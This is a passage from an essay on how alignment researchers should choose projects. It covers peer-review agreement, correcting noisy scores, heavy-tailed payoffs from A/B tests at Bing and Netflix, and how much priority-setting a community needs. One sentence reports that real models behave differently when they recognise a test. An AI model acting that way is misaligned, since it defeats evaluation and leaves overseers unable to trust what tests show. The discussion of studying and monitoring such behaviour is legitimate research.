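Slides from the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), quantify this using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After the panels had met, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Discussion had brought reviewers closer to others on their own panel, but not to those on other panels. This may also be why discussion did so little to raise agreement among the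 alignment researchers, since Baig and colleagues measured their agreement with people outside the conversation.

Reported agreement is higher at other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliability figures, on a similar scale, of 0.18 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement on proposals for European Union fellowships, and suggests that the proposals' quality may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal is strong, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell which is best.

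The findings differ partly because the studies covered different ranges of quality. All of Pier's applications had eventually won funding, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so the reviewers were trying to separate the excellent from the good. Weak applications are easier to recognise. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert reviewers did no better.

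But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was still low in an experiment where 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for other causes in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors such as experience, expertise and research area, and most of the effects they found were small.

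Two analyses of the same NIH records seem to disagree about whether the proposals that reviewers prefer turn out better. The first covered more than 130,000 funded grants and found that better scores were associated with more papers and citations, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier work. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) covered only the 102,740 of those grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within that group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% led to no citations.

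Both analyses can be right. Restricting the data to the best fifth removes most of the differences that reviewers can see. A weak correlation can also accompany a sizeable average difference when results vary enormously. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, an improvement of ten percentile points was associated with about 96 more citations, while the median grant had about 128. A funder would value 96 extra citations per grant but could not predict which grants would produce them.

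Neither analysis covers rejected proposals, because most of them never became NIH-funded projects. Reviewers' real skill is greater than these figures suggest if they mostly reject bad work, but smaller if they also reject unusual work that would have succeeded. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 medical researchers evaluate 150 proposals and found that a one standard deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

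The alignment researchers in TASTE, by contrast, tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel and less tractable. This may be because they were reading proposals written by a model. A model that writes 135 proposals will produce plenty of competent variations on existing work, so a new idea stands out. It is also unclear which group was right, because citations are an imperfect measure of good medical research and would be a worse measure of whether a project made AI safer.

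The grant evidence supports using a quick read to reject weak ideas for alignment projects, but it gives little reason to trust the ranking of the remaining ideas. A pilot can help most in choosing among those.

### What a given accuracy is worth

Even poor judgement has some value when there are many projects to choose from. Suppose the values of the possible projects follow a normal distribution, and a researcher's estimates have a correlation of r with the true values. If the researcher takes the best-looking of n projects, its value will on average exceed that of a randomly chosen project by

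r × e(n) standard deviations,

where e(n) is the average height of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten projects e(n) is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54r. If p is the share of pairs that the researcher ranks correctly, then r = sin(π(p − ½)). An accuracy of 60% gives the sine of 18°, which is 0.31.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation | Gain from best of 2 | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
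|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 2.03 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A researcher who chooses from ten projects with 60% accuracy gets just under a third of the gain that a perfect judge would get. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% increases the gain more than expanding the list from ten projects to a hundred.

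In the units of the earlier example, suppose a fellow's possible projects are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Picking the one that looks best out of ten, at 60% accuracy, then gains 2.4, or nearly three weeks of work. The desk analysis of A and B was worth only 0.4 because it compared two options, and the value of one was already known. Ranking ten ideas at ten minutes each takes less than two hours and is clearly worth doing. Spending two weeks on it makes sense only if that makes the ranking much more accurate, and none of these studies shows that it would.

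Asking more people should improve predictions if their errors are unrelated. If four such judges are each right about 60% of pairs, ranking by their average score would be right about 68% of the time. But judges who share misconceptions make the same errors, which averaging doesn't cancel out. The evidence so far is less encouraging than the calculation, since the majority vote of Wen's five experts was no better than chance and averaging scores did not improve agreement in TASTE.

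### Why the top-ranked project usually disappoints

The project at the top of a list is there partly because it is good and partly because somebody overestimated it. Suppose the fellow scores ten ideas out of 100, and each score is the idea's true value plus an unrelated error. The true values average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the fellow ranks 60% of pairs correctly, the errors must be large enough to give the scores a standard deviation of about 32. The highest score will then average about 100, but the project that gets it will be worth about 55 on average. If the fellow ranks 80% of pairs correctly, the highest score will average about 69, and the project will be worth about 62.

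This happens even when the scores are unbiased across the whole list, because picking the highest score selects for lucky errors. The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average:

expected value = average + r² × (score − average)

At 60% accuracy, r² is about 0.1, so a score of 100 becomes 55. The factor r² applies to raw scores that equal the true value plus error. If both scores and values are measured in standard deviations from their own averages, the factor is r instead.

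Few researchers know their own r, but two colleagues can estimate r², the factor for shrinking scores towards the average, by scoring the same list separately. If their errors are unrelated and of similar size, the correlation between their scores equals r². If they share misconceptions, the correlation will be too high, and the shrunken scores will still be too optimistic. The scores in TASTE averaged 2.5 out of 5, and 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. With those figures, one researcher's score of 5 should count as about 2.7.

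The average that estimates are shrunk towards has to be calculated from actual results or scores. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (2014) shrinks a charity evaluator's estimate of the benefit of malaria nets, which raises the cost of a year of healthy life from $45 to $97. The calculation multiplies the logarithm of healthy years per $100,000 by 0.9, which in effect treats one year per $100,000 as the average. The same calculation using healthy years per million dollars would give $122. A researcher can avoid this dependence on the choice of unit by using the average result of comparable past projects, or at least the average score on the list.

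Shrinking scores towards the average leaves their order unchanged when all are equally reliable, as Thrasymachus points out, but can change it when reliability varies. Suppose one idea scores 90 on paper and another scores 65 after a pilot, and that judges pick the better of two ideas about 60% of the time on paper and 80% after a pilot. If the average score is 50, the first score shrinks to 54 and the second to 60, so the fellow should prefer the second idea. Untested ideas will often have the highest scores on a list, because no result has yet lowered them.

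## Many small tests or a few large ones

A fellow who has decided to test ideas before choosing one still has to decide how many to test. In ten days, they could test two ideas for five days each or twenty for half a day each. Testing more ideas gives them more chances of finding an excellent one, but makes each test less accurate. The right balance depends largely on how much better the best ideas are than ordinary ones.

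### Heavy-tailed payoffs

Payoffs are heavy-tailed when a few projects account for a large share of the total value. In a normal distribution, such as that of adult height, extreme values are very rare. Among values at least two standard deviations above the average, only about one in 700 is at least four above it. Extreme values are much more common in a power law, where the chance that a project is worth more than x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, 35% of projects worth at least 10 are worth at least 20, and the same share of those worth at least 100 are worth at least 200. The best 1% of projects then account for 22% of the total value, and the best 10% account for 46%.

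The number of ideas matters more when their values are heavy-tailed. Under a power law, the typical value of the best of n ideas grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so with α = 1.5, going from 10 ideas to 80 multiplies it by about 4. Under a normal distribution, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 80 is 2.43 above it, so if ideas are worth 10 on average with a standard deviation of 5, the best one rises only from 17.7 to 22.1.

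A few dozen projects are too few to reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.57, going from 10 ideas to 80 multiplies the typical best value by 4, as it does under the power law. The power law gives another factor of 4 for each further eightfold increase, but the log-normal gives only 2.9 from 80 to 640 and 2.5 from 640 to 5,120.

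### Why a small test can be worth nothing

All those figures assume that the researcher can recognise the best idea. With a fixed budget, testing more ideas means testing each one less thoroughly, and a weak test may have no value.

Suppose project A is certain to be worth 10, and project B has a 20% chance of being worth 40 and is otherwise worth nothing. Raising the accuracy of an inquiry into B from 50% to 57% adds nothing to the expected value of the choice between them, but each further percentage point adds 0.14.

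Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, so the returns to information must rise before they fall. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that people facing such returns will not buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the intuition. When someone has a limited number of options, each one is best for a range of beliefs, so a result that changes their beliefs a little usually doesn't change which option is best.

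The result can fail when two options look equally good. If B's chance of success is 25%, which ties it with A, even an inquiry that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.15.

The value of a small test also depends on what kind of information it gives. Whitmeyer shows that the returns need not rise at first if people get the most useful information available for a given amount. A test with a one in ten chance of settling whether B will succeed, and a nine in ten chance of showing nothing, is worth a tenth as much as perfect information, or 0.6. A test that always gives weak evidence may be worth nothing. Researchers who can only run a small test should therefore look for one that might give a decisive answer.

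### The A/B testing model

Internet companies often test a change by showing the new version to some users and the old version to others, which they call an A/B test. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how a company should divide its users among such tests.

1. The company has many ideas. Each has an unknown true value, which may be negative, but past experiments show how such values are distributed.
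2. The company assigns n users to an idea. The result of the test is the idea's true value plus a random error, and the typical size of the error (the standard error) is proportional to 1/√n.
3. The company combines the result with the distribution of past values, using Bayes's rule, and adopts every idea whose expected value is then positive.
4. The payoff is the sum of the true values of all the adopted ideas.

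The company should concentrate its users on a few tests if doubling the size of a test more than doubles its value, and spread them over many if it less than doubles the value.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of a test when the prior is a normal distribution. Its example is a firm with 1,000 business units and an idea that the firm expects to lower revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of five points. By the formula, testing the idea in 10 units is worth 0.013% of revenue, testing it in 100 is worth 0.26%, and testing it in all 1,000 is worth 0.40%. The first tenfold increase in size multiplies the value by 19 and the second by only 1.5. The smallest test is worth so little because its standard error is 9.5 points, so only an extremely good result could persuade the firm to adopt the idea.

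Very heavy tails reverse this. A small test misses modest improvements, but it can still detect enormous ones, which now account for most of the value. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft of the published paper, explains the reversal with a rough calculation. If the company adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above the mean, it will catch almost every idea whose true value is at least seven standard errors above the mean. Under a power law, the total value of those ideas is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

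If the company replaces one test with four, each a quarter of the size, the standard errors double. An idea's effect then has to be twice as large to be distinguished from noise.

| Tail exponent α | Value of one quarter-size test, if the full test is worth 1 | Value of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

Splitting the test adds value if α is below 3 and loses value if α is above 3. The third moment, the average of the cubed values, also becomes infinite at an exponent of 3. Azevedo and colleagues prove that the first few users are extremely valuable when α is below 3 and have no marginal value when it is above 3. Radner and Stiglitz did not encounter the case where α is below 3 because their assumptions effectively limited how good an idea could be.

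The table applies only to tests that are already fairly small. Once a test is very large, adding users improves decisions only about ideas whose value is close to zero, where a mistake hardly matters, so splitting it into smaller tests is worthwhile whatever the distribution.

A log-normal distribution has a finite third moment, so by this criterion a sufficiently tiny test is worthless, but tests of a practical size may be much larger than that. For the log-normal above, the same rough calculation shows that if the original test could detect projects worth ten times the median, splitting it into four multiplies the value found by 2.7. If it could detect only projects worth 100 times the median, the multiplier falls to 1.6, and at 1,000 times the median splitting slightly reduces the value found. A researcher who suspects a log-normal should therefore still run many small tests, but should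 stop shrinking them when they could detect only exceptionally valuable projects.

### What Bing's experiments showed

In the 2018 draft, Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, out of an initial 1,505. The average experiment had 19 million users. The main measure was the share of searches in which people found what they were looking for. Most changes made almost no difference, but the largest measured improvement was 1.5%. That is 24 times the standard deviation of all the results, which would practically never happen if they followed a normal distribution.

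The team estimated a tail exponent of 1.15, far below 3. It later used a value of 1.31 in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. Another draft, quoted in a marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of Bing's historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. One change to the way Bing displayed advertisements was worth over $100 million a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments. The change took an engineer only a few days, but nobody tried it for months. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and finds a simple change that valuable only once every few years.

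With tails this heavy, small tests capture most of the value. The 2018 draft estimates that an experiment with 1 million users would be worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by 18.5%, or by 17% in the draft quoted in the newsletter. The rough calculation gives a similar result. With α at 1.15, spreading the users over 1.2 times as many tests multiplies the value by 1.2^0.925, or 1.18.

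Bing could find many of those extra ideas simply by filtering less. In the part of the company for which the team had most detail, human raters assessed each change before it reached any users, and about 20% of changes failed this check. The ratings seemed to predict the results of real experiments poorly, so the rejected ideas were probably about as good as the others. Testing was a better way to judge ideas than desk analysis here, but only because Bing had already built a system that made each test easy to run.

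Bing's long-run measures, which track whether people keep using the search engine, had estimated exponents of about 4 and 3.8, which instead favours a few large tests. However, for one of these measures the results varied by 0.158%, the same as the average standard error. Nearly all the variation could have been noise, so the experiments were too small to show much about the tail. Engineers considered these measures more important than the short-run ones but mostly had to decide without them.

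Faulty experiments can also make a distribution look heavy-tailed, since a few large errors look like a few large successes. Azevedo and colleagues therefore discarded experiments with any sign of technical trouble. They also warn against applying the Bing results to newer products or unrelated fields, where researchers would need to measure the distribution themselves.

### Small tests without heavy tails

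Many small tests can be best even when payoffs follow a normal distribution. If the firm with 1,000 business units expected its idea to make no difference on average, adopting and rejecting it would have the same expected value, and a test in 10 units would be worth 0.93% of revenue. A test in 100 units would be worth 1.7%, less than twice as much.

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found something similar at Netflix, where the effects of new ideas are centred near zero. If tests had no cost, the best way to allocate 250 million users would be to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix does. With a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests was lower, but still at least several times the number Netflix runs.

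These results depend on the company using a lenient rule for adopting ideas. Companies usually require a result that a worthless idea would match less than 5% of the time. Sudijono and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for one Netflix programme is closer to 50%, and *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) reached 45% for eBay. The usual 5% rule would be right at Netflix if adopting an idea took several engineers about a year, or if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

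Three months is a lot of time for a researcher to spend on an idea, so a faint positive result is not enough to justify it. In the Bing data, the threshold for adopting an idea rises quickly with the cost of adoption. If adoption cost nothing, Bing should adopt any idea whose result is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If adoption cost as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold would be 2.39 standard errors, according to the 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues. Multiplying that cost by five would raise the threshold only to 3.61.

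The threshold rises slowly at that point because heavy tails change how much to trust a result. Shrinking every score towards the average by the same proportion is right for a normal distribution. With a heavy tail, small and medium-sized results should shrink much more, because they are probably luck, while a result many standard errors from zero should hardly shrink at all.

A large percentage change does not by itself make a result an outlier in this sense. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) examined a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons on a website raised clicks by 55%. The original result was only about two standard errors from zero, and much larger tests found little or no effect. If the true effect is small, a small test can reach the usual level of significance only by exaggerating it, so anyone who runs many small tests should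 expect to repeat those with the best results on a larger scale.

### How unequal research payoffs are

Research output is very unequal by the available measures. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of Citation Distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results fitted a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.14 in the natural logarithm. With that spread, the most cited tenth of papers receive 44% of the citations, and the typical best of 80 papers has 2.7 times as many citations as the typical best of 10. That ratio is well above the 1.6 in the normal example but below the 4 in the power-law example.

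Financial returns are often more concentrated. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight datasets on the returns from inventions and innovations, including patents, and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and found that a power law described individual performance better than a normal distribution did, though that comparison does not rule out a log-normal distribution.

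Nobody has measured how the value of alignment research is distributed across projects, and citations are a poor substitute. Researchers scored the proposals in TASTE on a five-point scale, which cannot show a heavy tail because the best possible score is only five times the worst. Most funders also have far too few projects to estimate the tail. Even with 60 finished projects and a reliable way to value them, a funder who estimated a tail exponent of 2 from the best six would have a margin of error of about 1.6 in either direction, too wide to tell whether the true exponent was above or below 3.

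Alignment payoffs are plausibly heavy-tailed, since other research payoffs are. Some effective altruists use heavy tails to argue for more evaluation of projects. But heavy tails favour running many small tests only if those tests can find the large successes.

### Whether the result carries over to alignment

Some large successes in alignment show up quickly. Perez didn't need statistics to see that a language model could write his test questions. Similarly, some adjustments to a model's internal activity take so little work that a researcher can try one in an afternoon and see whether the model's behaviour changes markedly.

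Methods for preventing rare failures are much harder to test this way. Suppose a new training method would cut a model's rate of dangerous behaviour from one conversation in 1,000 to one in 10,000, which would be a major success. In a test of 100 conversations, the researcher would see no dangerous behaviour 90% of the time without the method and 99% with it. It takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Other successes may appear only in larger models than the researcher can afford, or, as with ARC's conjecture, only after months of thought. A quick measure may also miss what matters, as Bing's short-run measures might.

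The A/B testing model assumes that the values of the ideas are independent, but ten variations on one kind of probe may all fail for the same reason. If the values of ten ideas have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best exceeds the average by only 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if they are independent. Four or five independent ideas would do as well. A researcher choosing what to test should therefore prefer ideas that rest on different assumptions, even if some look slightly weaker.

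Failed tests must also do little harm. A failed experiment on a small model usually wastes only time and compute. Relying on a false success is much worse. For example, a company might deploy a model because a small test wrongly suggested that a monitoring method would catch its misbehaviour. The Netflix calculation applies here, since a company that cares far more about losses than gains needs a strict threshold. Small tests can find candidate methods, but a company should run large tests before it depends on a method.

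The table gives a rough judgement of how well different kinds of alignment work meet these conditions and the need for a good supply of ideas.

| Kind of work | Large successes show in small tests | Ideas are independent | A false success does little harm | Supply of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, prompts and adjustments to internal activity | Often | Partly | Yes, until someone relies on it | Large |
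| Fine-tuning methods | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, until someone relies on it | Large |
| Changes to pretraining data | Only if small models behave like large ones | Partly | Less so, since it may lead to an expensive training run | Moderate |
| Preventing rare, severe failures | Seldom | Partly | No | Moderate |
| Theory | Seldom | Varies | Mostly, though it may misdirect months of work | Small |

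Another difference from Bing is that a fellow can usually carry out only one idea. Suppose the values of the ideas are normally distributed and a one-day test has an error as large as the spread in those values. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the test's length. The table shows how many standard deviations better than average the chosen idea would be if the fellow spends ten days testing.

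| Ideas tested | Days on each | Gain with no set-up time | Gain if each test needs half a day of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 20 | ½ | 1.08 | 0 |
| 40 | ¼ | 0.97 | Not possible |

If tests need no set-up time, testing anywhere from ten to twenty ideas is about equally good. The best number falls to about seven if each test takes half a day to set up. A heavy-tailed distribution of value across ideas would favour testing more of them, if such short tests could reveal the large successes. Sharing code between tests also favours testing more ideas, because it reduces the set-up time for each test.

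A fellow with only two ideas cannot use the ten days this way. Testing each idea for one day gains 0.40 standard deviations, and testing each for five days gains 0.51. If a standard deviation is worth 5 units, the extra eight days of testing add about 0.6 units but take up project time worth 1.3 units. The fellow should test each idea for a day, then either start on the better one or spend some of the time saved looking for a third.

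## How much priority-setting a research community needs

A research fellow looking for another idea will usually start from someone else's list of priorities. Alignment researchers have plenty of these lists, partly because many of the field's early funders and researchers came from effective altruism, where people had spent years ranking the world's problems. Writing a list takes time that the same people could spend on research, so a community has to decide how much of this work it needs.

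### Where the habit comes from

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell set out to choose causes more systematically than foundations usually do. According to its post *Strategic cause selection*, which Open Philanthropy later republished, the typical philanthropist picked broad areas such as education or the environment "from the heart", and staff analysed only what to do within them. GiveWell guessed that the choice of area explained most of the variation in how much good philanthropists did.

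Holden Karnofsky developed three criteria for the choice around 2013, according to a wiki entry by Pablo (2022). Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, puts them as questions. Importance is how big the problem is, neglectedness is how much work people are already doing on it, and tractability is whether more work would make progress. The three are really factors in an equation, as *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* points out, though very few people try to solve it:

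good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units, and each 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of it. If the field spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and is worth 1 unit. If the field spends only $10 million, the same $1 million is a 10% increase and is worth 10 units.

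GiveWell soon applied the method to AI in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a "shallow overview", which staff write in a fixed amount of time to help decide what to research further. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy, rating it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. Some researchers already had the habit of analysing priorities when they came to AI. Paul Christiano argued in 2013–14 that working out priorities might itself be the best cause.

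### The case for more of it

*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020) summarises Christiano's argument that some causes do far more good than others, that hardly anyone had studied which ones, and that the little existing work suggested progress was difficult but possible. Christiano also argued that even a failed attempt would show why the question is hard.

The post's author ran the effective altruism community in London until 2017, assuming that somebody else was doing priority-setting research, and then found that almost nobody was. The author marked the community out of ten on five kinds of work. It got 6 for research on the long-term future, 5 for basic comparisons of causes, 2 for how to use political influence rather than money, 1 for evidence beyond randomised trials, and 0 for how priorities change under different ethical views. The total was 28%. One explanation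 was that organisations started by comparing causes, reached a conclusion, and then specialised in the causes they had chosen. They still made the area look occupied, which discouraged newcomers and funders.

Rethink Priorities (2025), in *Doing Prioritization Better*, later estimated how ten organisations divided their effort. The equivalent of 198 full-time staff (89%) compared projects within a single cause, 19.5 (9%) compared causes, and 4 (2%) compared projects across causes. The Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre, did four-fifths of the work comparing causes. The count is broad, since it treats all research staff at GovAI, an AI governance centre, as setting priorities. Leaving GovAI out lowers the within-cause share only to 88%.

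Rethink Priorities suspects that this split is badly wrong, but a count of staff doesn't measure what each kind of work achieves. The post says it would help to know how much causes differ from one another, and how much projects do. Comparing causes deserves the time if causes differ greatly and the projects within each differ little, but people should compare projects directly if projects differ more than causes do. An alignment funder has the same question about agendas and the projects within them, and nobody has measured which differ more.

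### A model that recommends mostly searching and comparing

*How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?* (2025) makes a much bolder case. Its author wrote it in 2022 and no longer endorses every conclusion. It divides effort into searching for new projects, comparing known ones, and direct work. It assumes that project value follows a power law, no project does harm, and the total budget is fixed. It makes three main claims.

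- A community should spend more than half its effort searching for new projects.
- Someone with k equally promising, uncorrelated projects should put as much effort into evaluating each one as into carrying out the best. With nine projects, evaluation takes 90% of the effort.
- If the projects are strongly correlated, direct work should get a larger share, something like 1/√k or 1/log k. With nine projects, the first of these is a third.

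The author thinks each of the three claims is more likely false than true, giving the first a 45% chance of being true and the other two 40% each. The author gives only a 20–25% chance that a claim is true and the model is mostly right about why. The second and third claims also assume that evaluation will identify the best project, which the author calls "quite an unrealistic assumption".

A simplified version of the search problem shows what the first claim depends on. Suppose a researcher spends a share s of their time searching, finds projects in proportion to that time, recognises the best one and spends the rest of the time on it. Under a power law with exponent α, the total value is proportional to

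s^(1/α) × (1 − s)

which is largest when s = 1/(1 + α). The best share is therefore above half only if α is below 1, and in that case the average project would have infinite value. With the exponent of 1.15 estimated for Bing, the share is 47%. With an exponent of 3 it is 25%.

Poor judgement makes the best share of time to spend searching much lower still. The table gives this share for a search that turns up a few dozen projects.

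| How project values vary | Researcher recognises the best project | Researcher ranks 60% of pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Log-normal, as unequal as citations | 33% | 13% |
| Log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1.57 in the natural logarithm | 40% | 17% |

Nobody knows which row fits alignment, but 60% is more likely too high than too low for judgements made on paper, given how little the researchers in TASTE agreed. The author's comparison with industry also suggests a modest share. Smaller models used 12% of the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3, though some of that may have been for simple checks, and Google used perhaps 10–30% of the computing for its T5 model on experiments that compared designs.

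The second claim fails a simpler test. Suppose a project's value is proportional to the time spent on it. The best of nine projects can't be worth more than all nine together, so on average it is worth at most nine times as much as one picked at random. A researcher who spends 90% of their time evaluating projects has a tenth left to work on the best one, and so on average produces at most nine-tenths of the value they would have produced by picking at random and starting at once. The claim can hold only if the average value is infinite, as it is under the power law the author uses as an approximation, or if extra work on a project soon adds little.

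Correlation between projects' values weakens the case for evaluating them, because the best project is then less far ahead of the others. If nine projects have values that average 10, with a standard deviation of 5 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best will average 15.3. A researcher who spent two-thirds of the time identifying it, as the third claim suggests, would get a third of that, or 5.1.

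An inaccurate evaluation can also do harm if people follow it. Wildeford (2016), in *How should we prioritize cause prioritization?*, imagines a foundation choosing between malaria nets, which would certainly save 10,000 lives, and an animal charity's advertising campaign, which has a one in ten chance of saving a million. If animals' and people's lives count equally, as the example assumes, the campaign would save 100,000 lives on average, so the foundation should fund it by default. Following an adviser who is right 95% of the time about whether the campaign will work raises the average to 103,600, but following one who guesses at random lowers it to 55,000.

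By the same arithmetic, following the adviser does more harm than good unless the adviser is right at least 92% of the time, because wrongly rejecting the campaign loses 990,000 lives and wrongly accepting it loses 10,000. A foundation that knew its adviser was less accurate than that would ignore the advice, but published rankings seldom come with an error rate. Heavy-tailed payoffs therefore increase both the value of good evaluation and the damage from a confident but mistaken rejection.

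### Steering a field that can't test its final product

Some alignment researchers also want more analysis because ordinary research might never reveal which agendas are sound. *Disagreements about Alignment* borrows the terms "rowing" and "steering" from effective altruism, using the first for work within an agenda and the second for work on whether the agenda's assumptions hold.

In physics, experiments eventually settle disputes between theories that predict different results. Alignment researchers, however, want methods that will work on systems more capable than any they can test today, and some of them think they will get only one attempt. Two agendas might both succeed on current models while making opposite assumptions about later ones. The post therefore recommends that researchers state their assumptions and invite others to attack them. The aim is for researchers to agree on what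 each agenda would achieve if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which is best.

Stuart Armstrong, for example, argued that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values if we can assume the person is as irrational as we like. This undermines plans for an AI to learn what people want only by watching them, and no amount of progress within such a plan would have revealed the problem.

The objections to steering are mostly practical. Judging an agenda takes years of experience, so the people who can do it well are also the ones whose research time is most valuable. If everyone defers to them, one person's mistake can close off a promising line of work. Readers of the post also disagreed about whether ranking agendas matters when funders will pay for every plausible one. It probably does, because researchers are still scarce.

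Researchers disagree more deeply about how much they can learn from current models. The more these models resemble the systems people worry about, the more likely it is that evidence from them will carry over. Researchers can already study real models that behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that was once hypothetical. In the discussion of *Paradigm building from first principles*, an alignment researcher from outside effective altruism doubts that the field lacks foundations. He hears that claim almost exclusively on forums linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community, and thinks it reveals more about effective altruism than about alignment.

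The case for priority-setting is strongest when it produces something as specific as Armstrong's argument, because researchers can discover that a named assumption is false or use it to design an experiment. A general debate about which agenda is most promising can go on indefinitely.

### Crowding, fit and plurality

Rankings are useful only if people act on them, and many people can't or won't change field. *The case against "EA cause areas"* gives the example of a cancer researcher who knows, from every discussion of careers she has heard, that her personal fit should count. She still feels that staying in cancer research is a lapse, because a general ranking can't account for one person's fit. Someone who will stay in their field regardless of its rank gains nothing from agonising further over the ranking.

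A researcher's fit with a topic can easily outweigh differences in importance between topics. If one topic is 50% more important but a researcher would be half as productive in it, moving would reduce the value of their work by a quarter. *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness* argues that fit would stop mattering if some causes were 10³⁰ times better than others, as longtermists sometimes suggest, but doubts that they are. By contrast, *Taking prioritisation within EA seriously* argues that many people say their choice of career matters greatly for their impact without having absorbed what that implies. Both can be right, since a new graduate has much more freedom to move than a researcher with ten years in a field.

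A shared ranking can also lead too many people to work on the same agenda. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between agendas A and B, and quadrupling the number of people on an agenda only doubles its output. The table compares a case where A is slightly better with one where B is poor.

| Division of researchers | A is 20% better than B | B is a tenth as good as A |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 12.00 | 10.00 |
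| Half on each | 15.56 | 7.78 |
| Best possible division | 15.62 (59 on A) | 10.05 (99 on A) |

When both agendas are good, knowing exactly which is better adds less than half a per cent to the value of an even split, while putting everyone on the better one loses nearly a quarter of the value. When one agenda is poor, identifying it adds 29%. A community with returns like these should focus its priority-setting on rejecting weak agendas and divide its researchers roughly evenly among the good ones.

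Joey (2024) reaches a similar view in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, drawing on experience at Ambitious Impact, which helps people found charities. Joey argues that the best causes are hard to rank against each other but easy to tell from much weaker ones, and favours keeping a list of about five top causes. Each cause has a limited supply of founders, ideas and funding, so the tenth new animal charity in a year would probably do less good than the first new charity for people, even if animal charities were better on average. A community that already works on several causes is also more likely to add another when someone discovers it. The corresponding argument in alignment is Christiano's case for a backup agenda that would not fail together with existing methods.

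A community can pursue several priorities even if each member works on only one. A reader of Joey's post objected that people at the frontier of a field get very high returns from specialising, and that two half-time jobs in different causes are unlikely to beat one full-time job.

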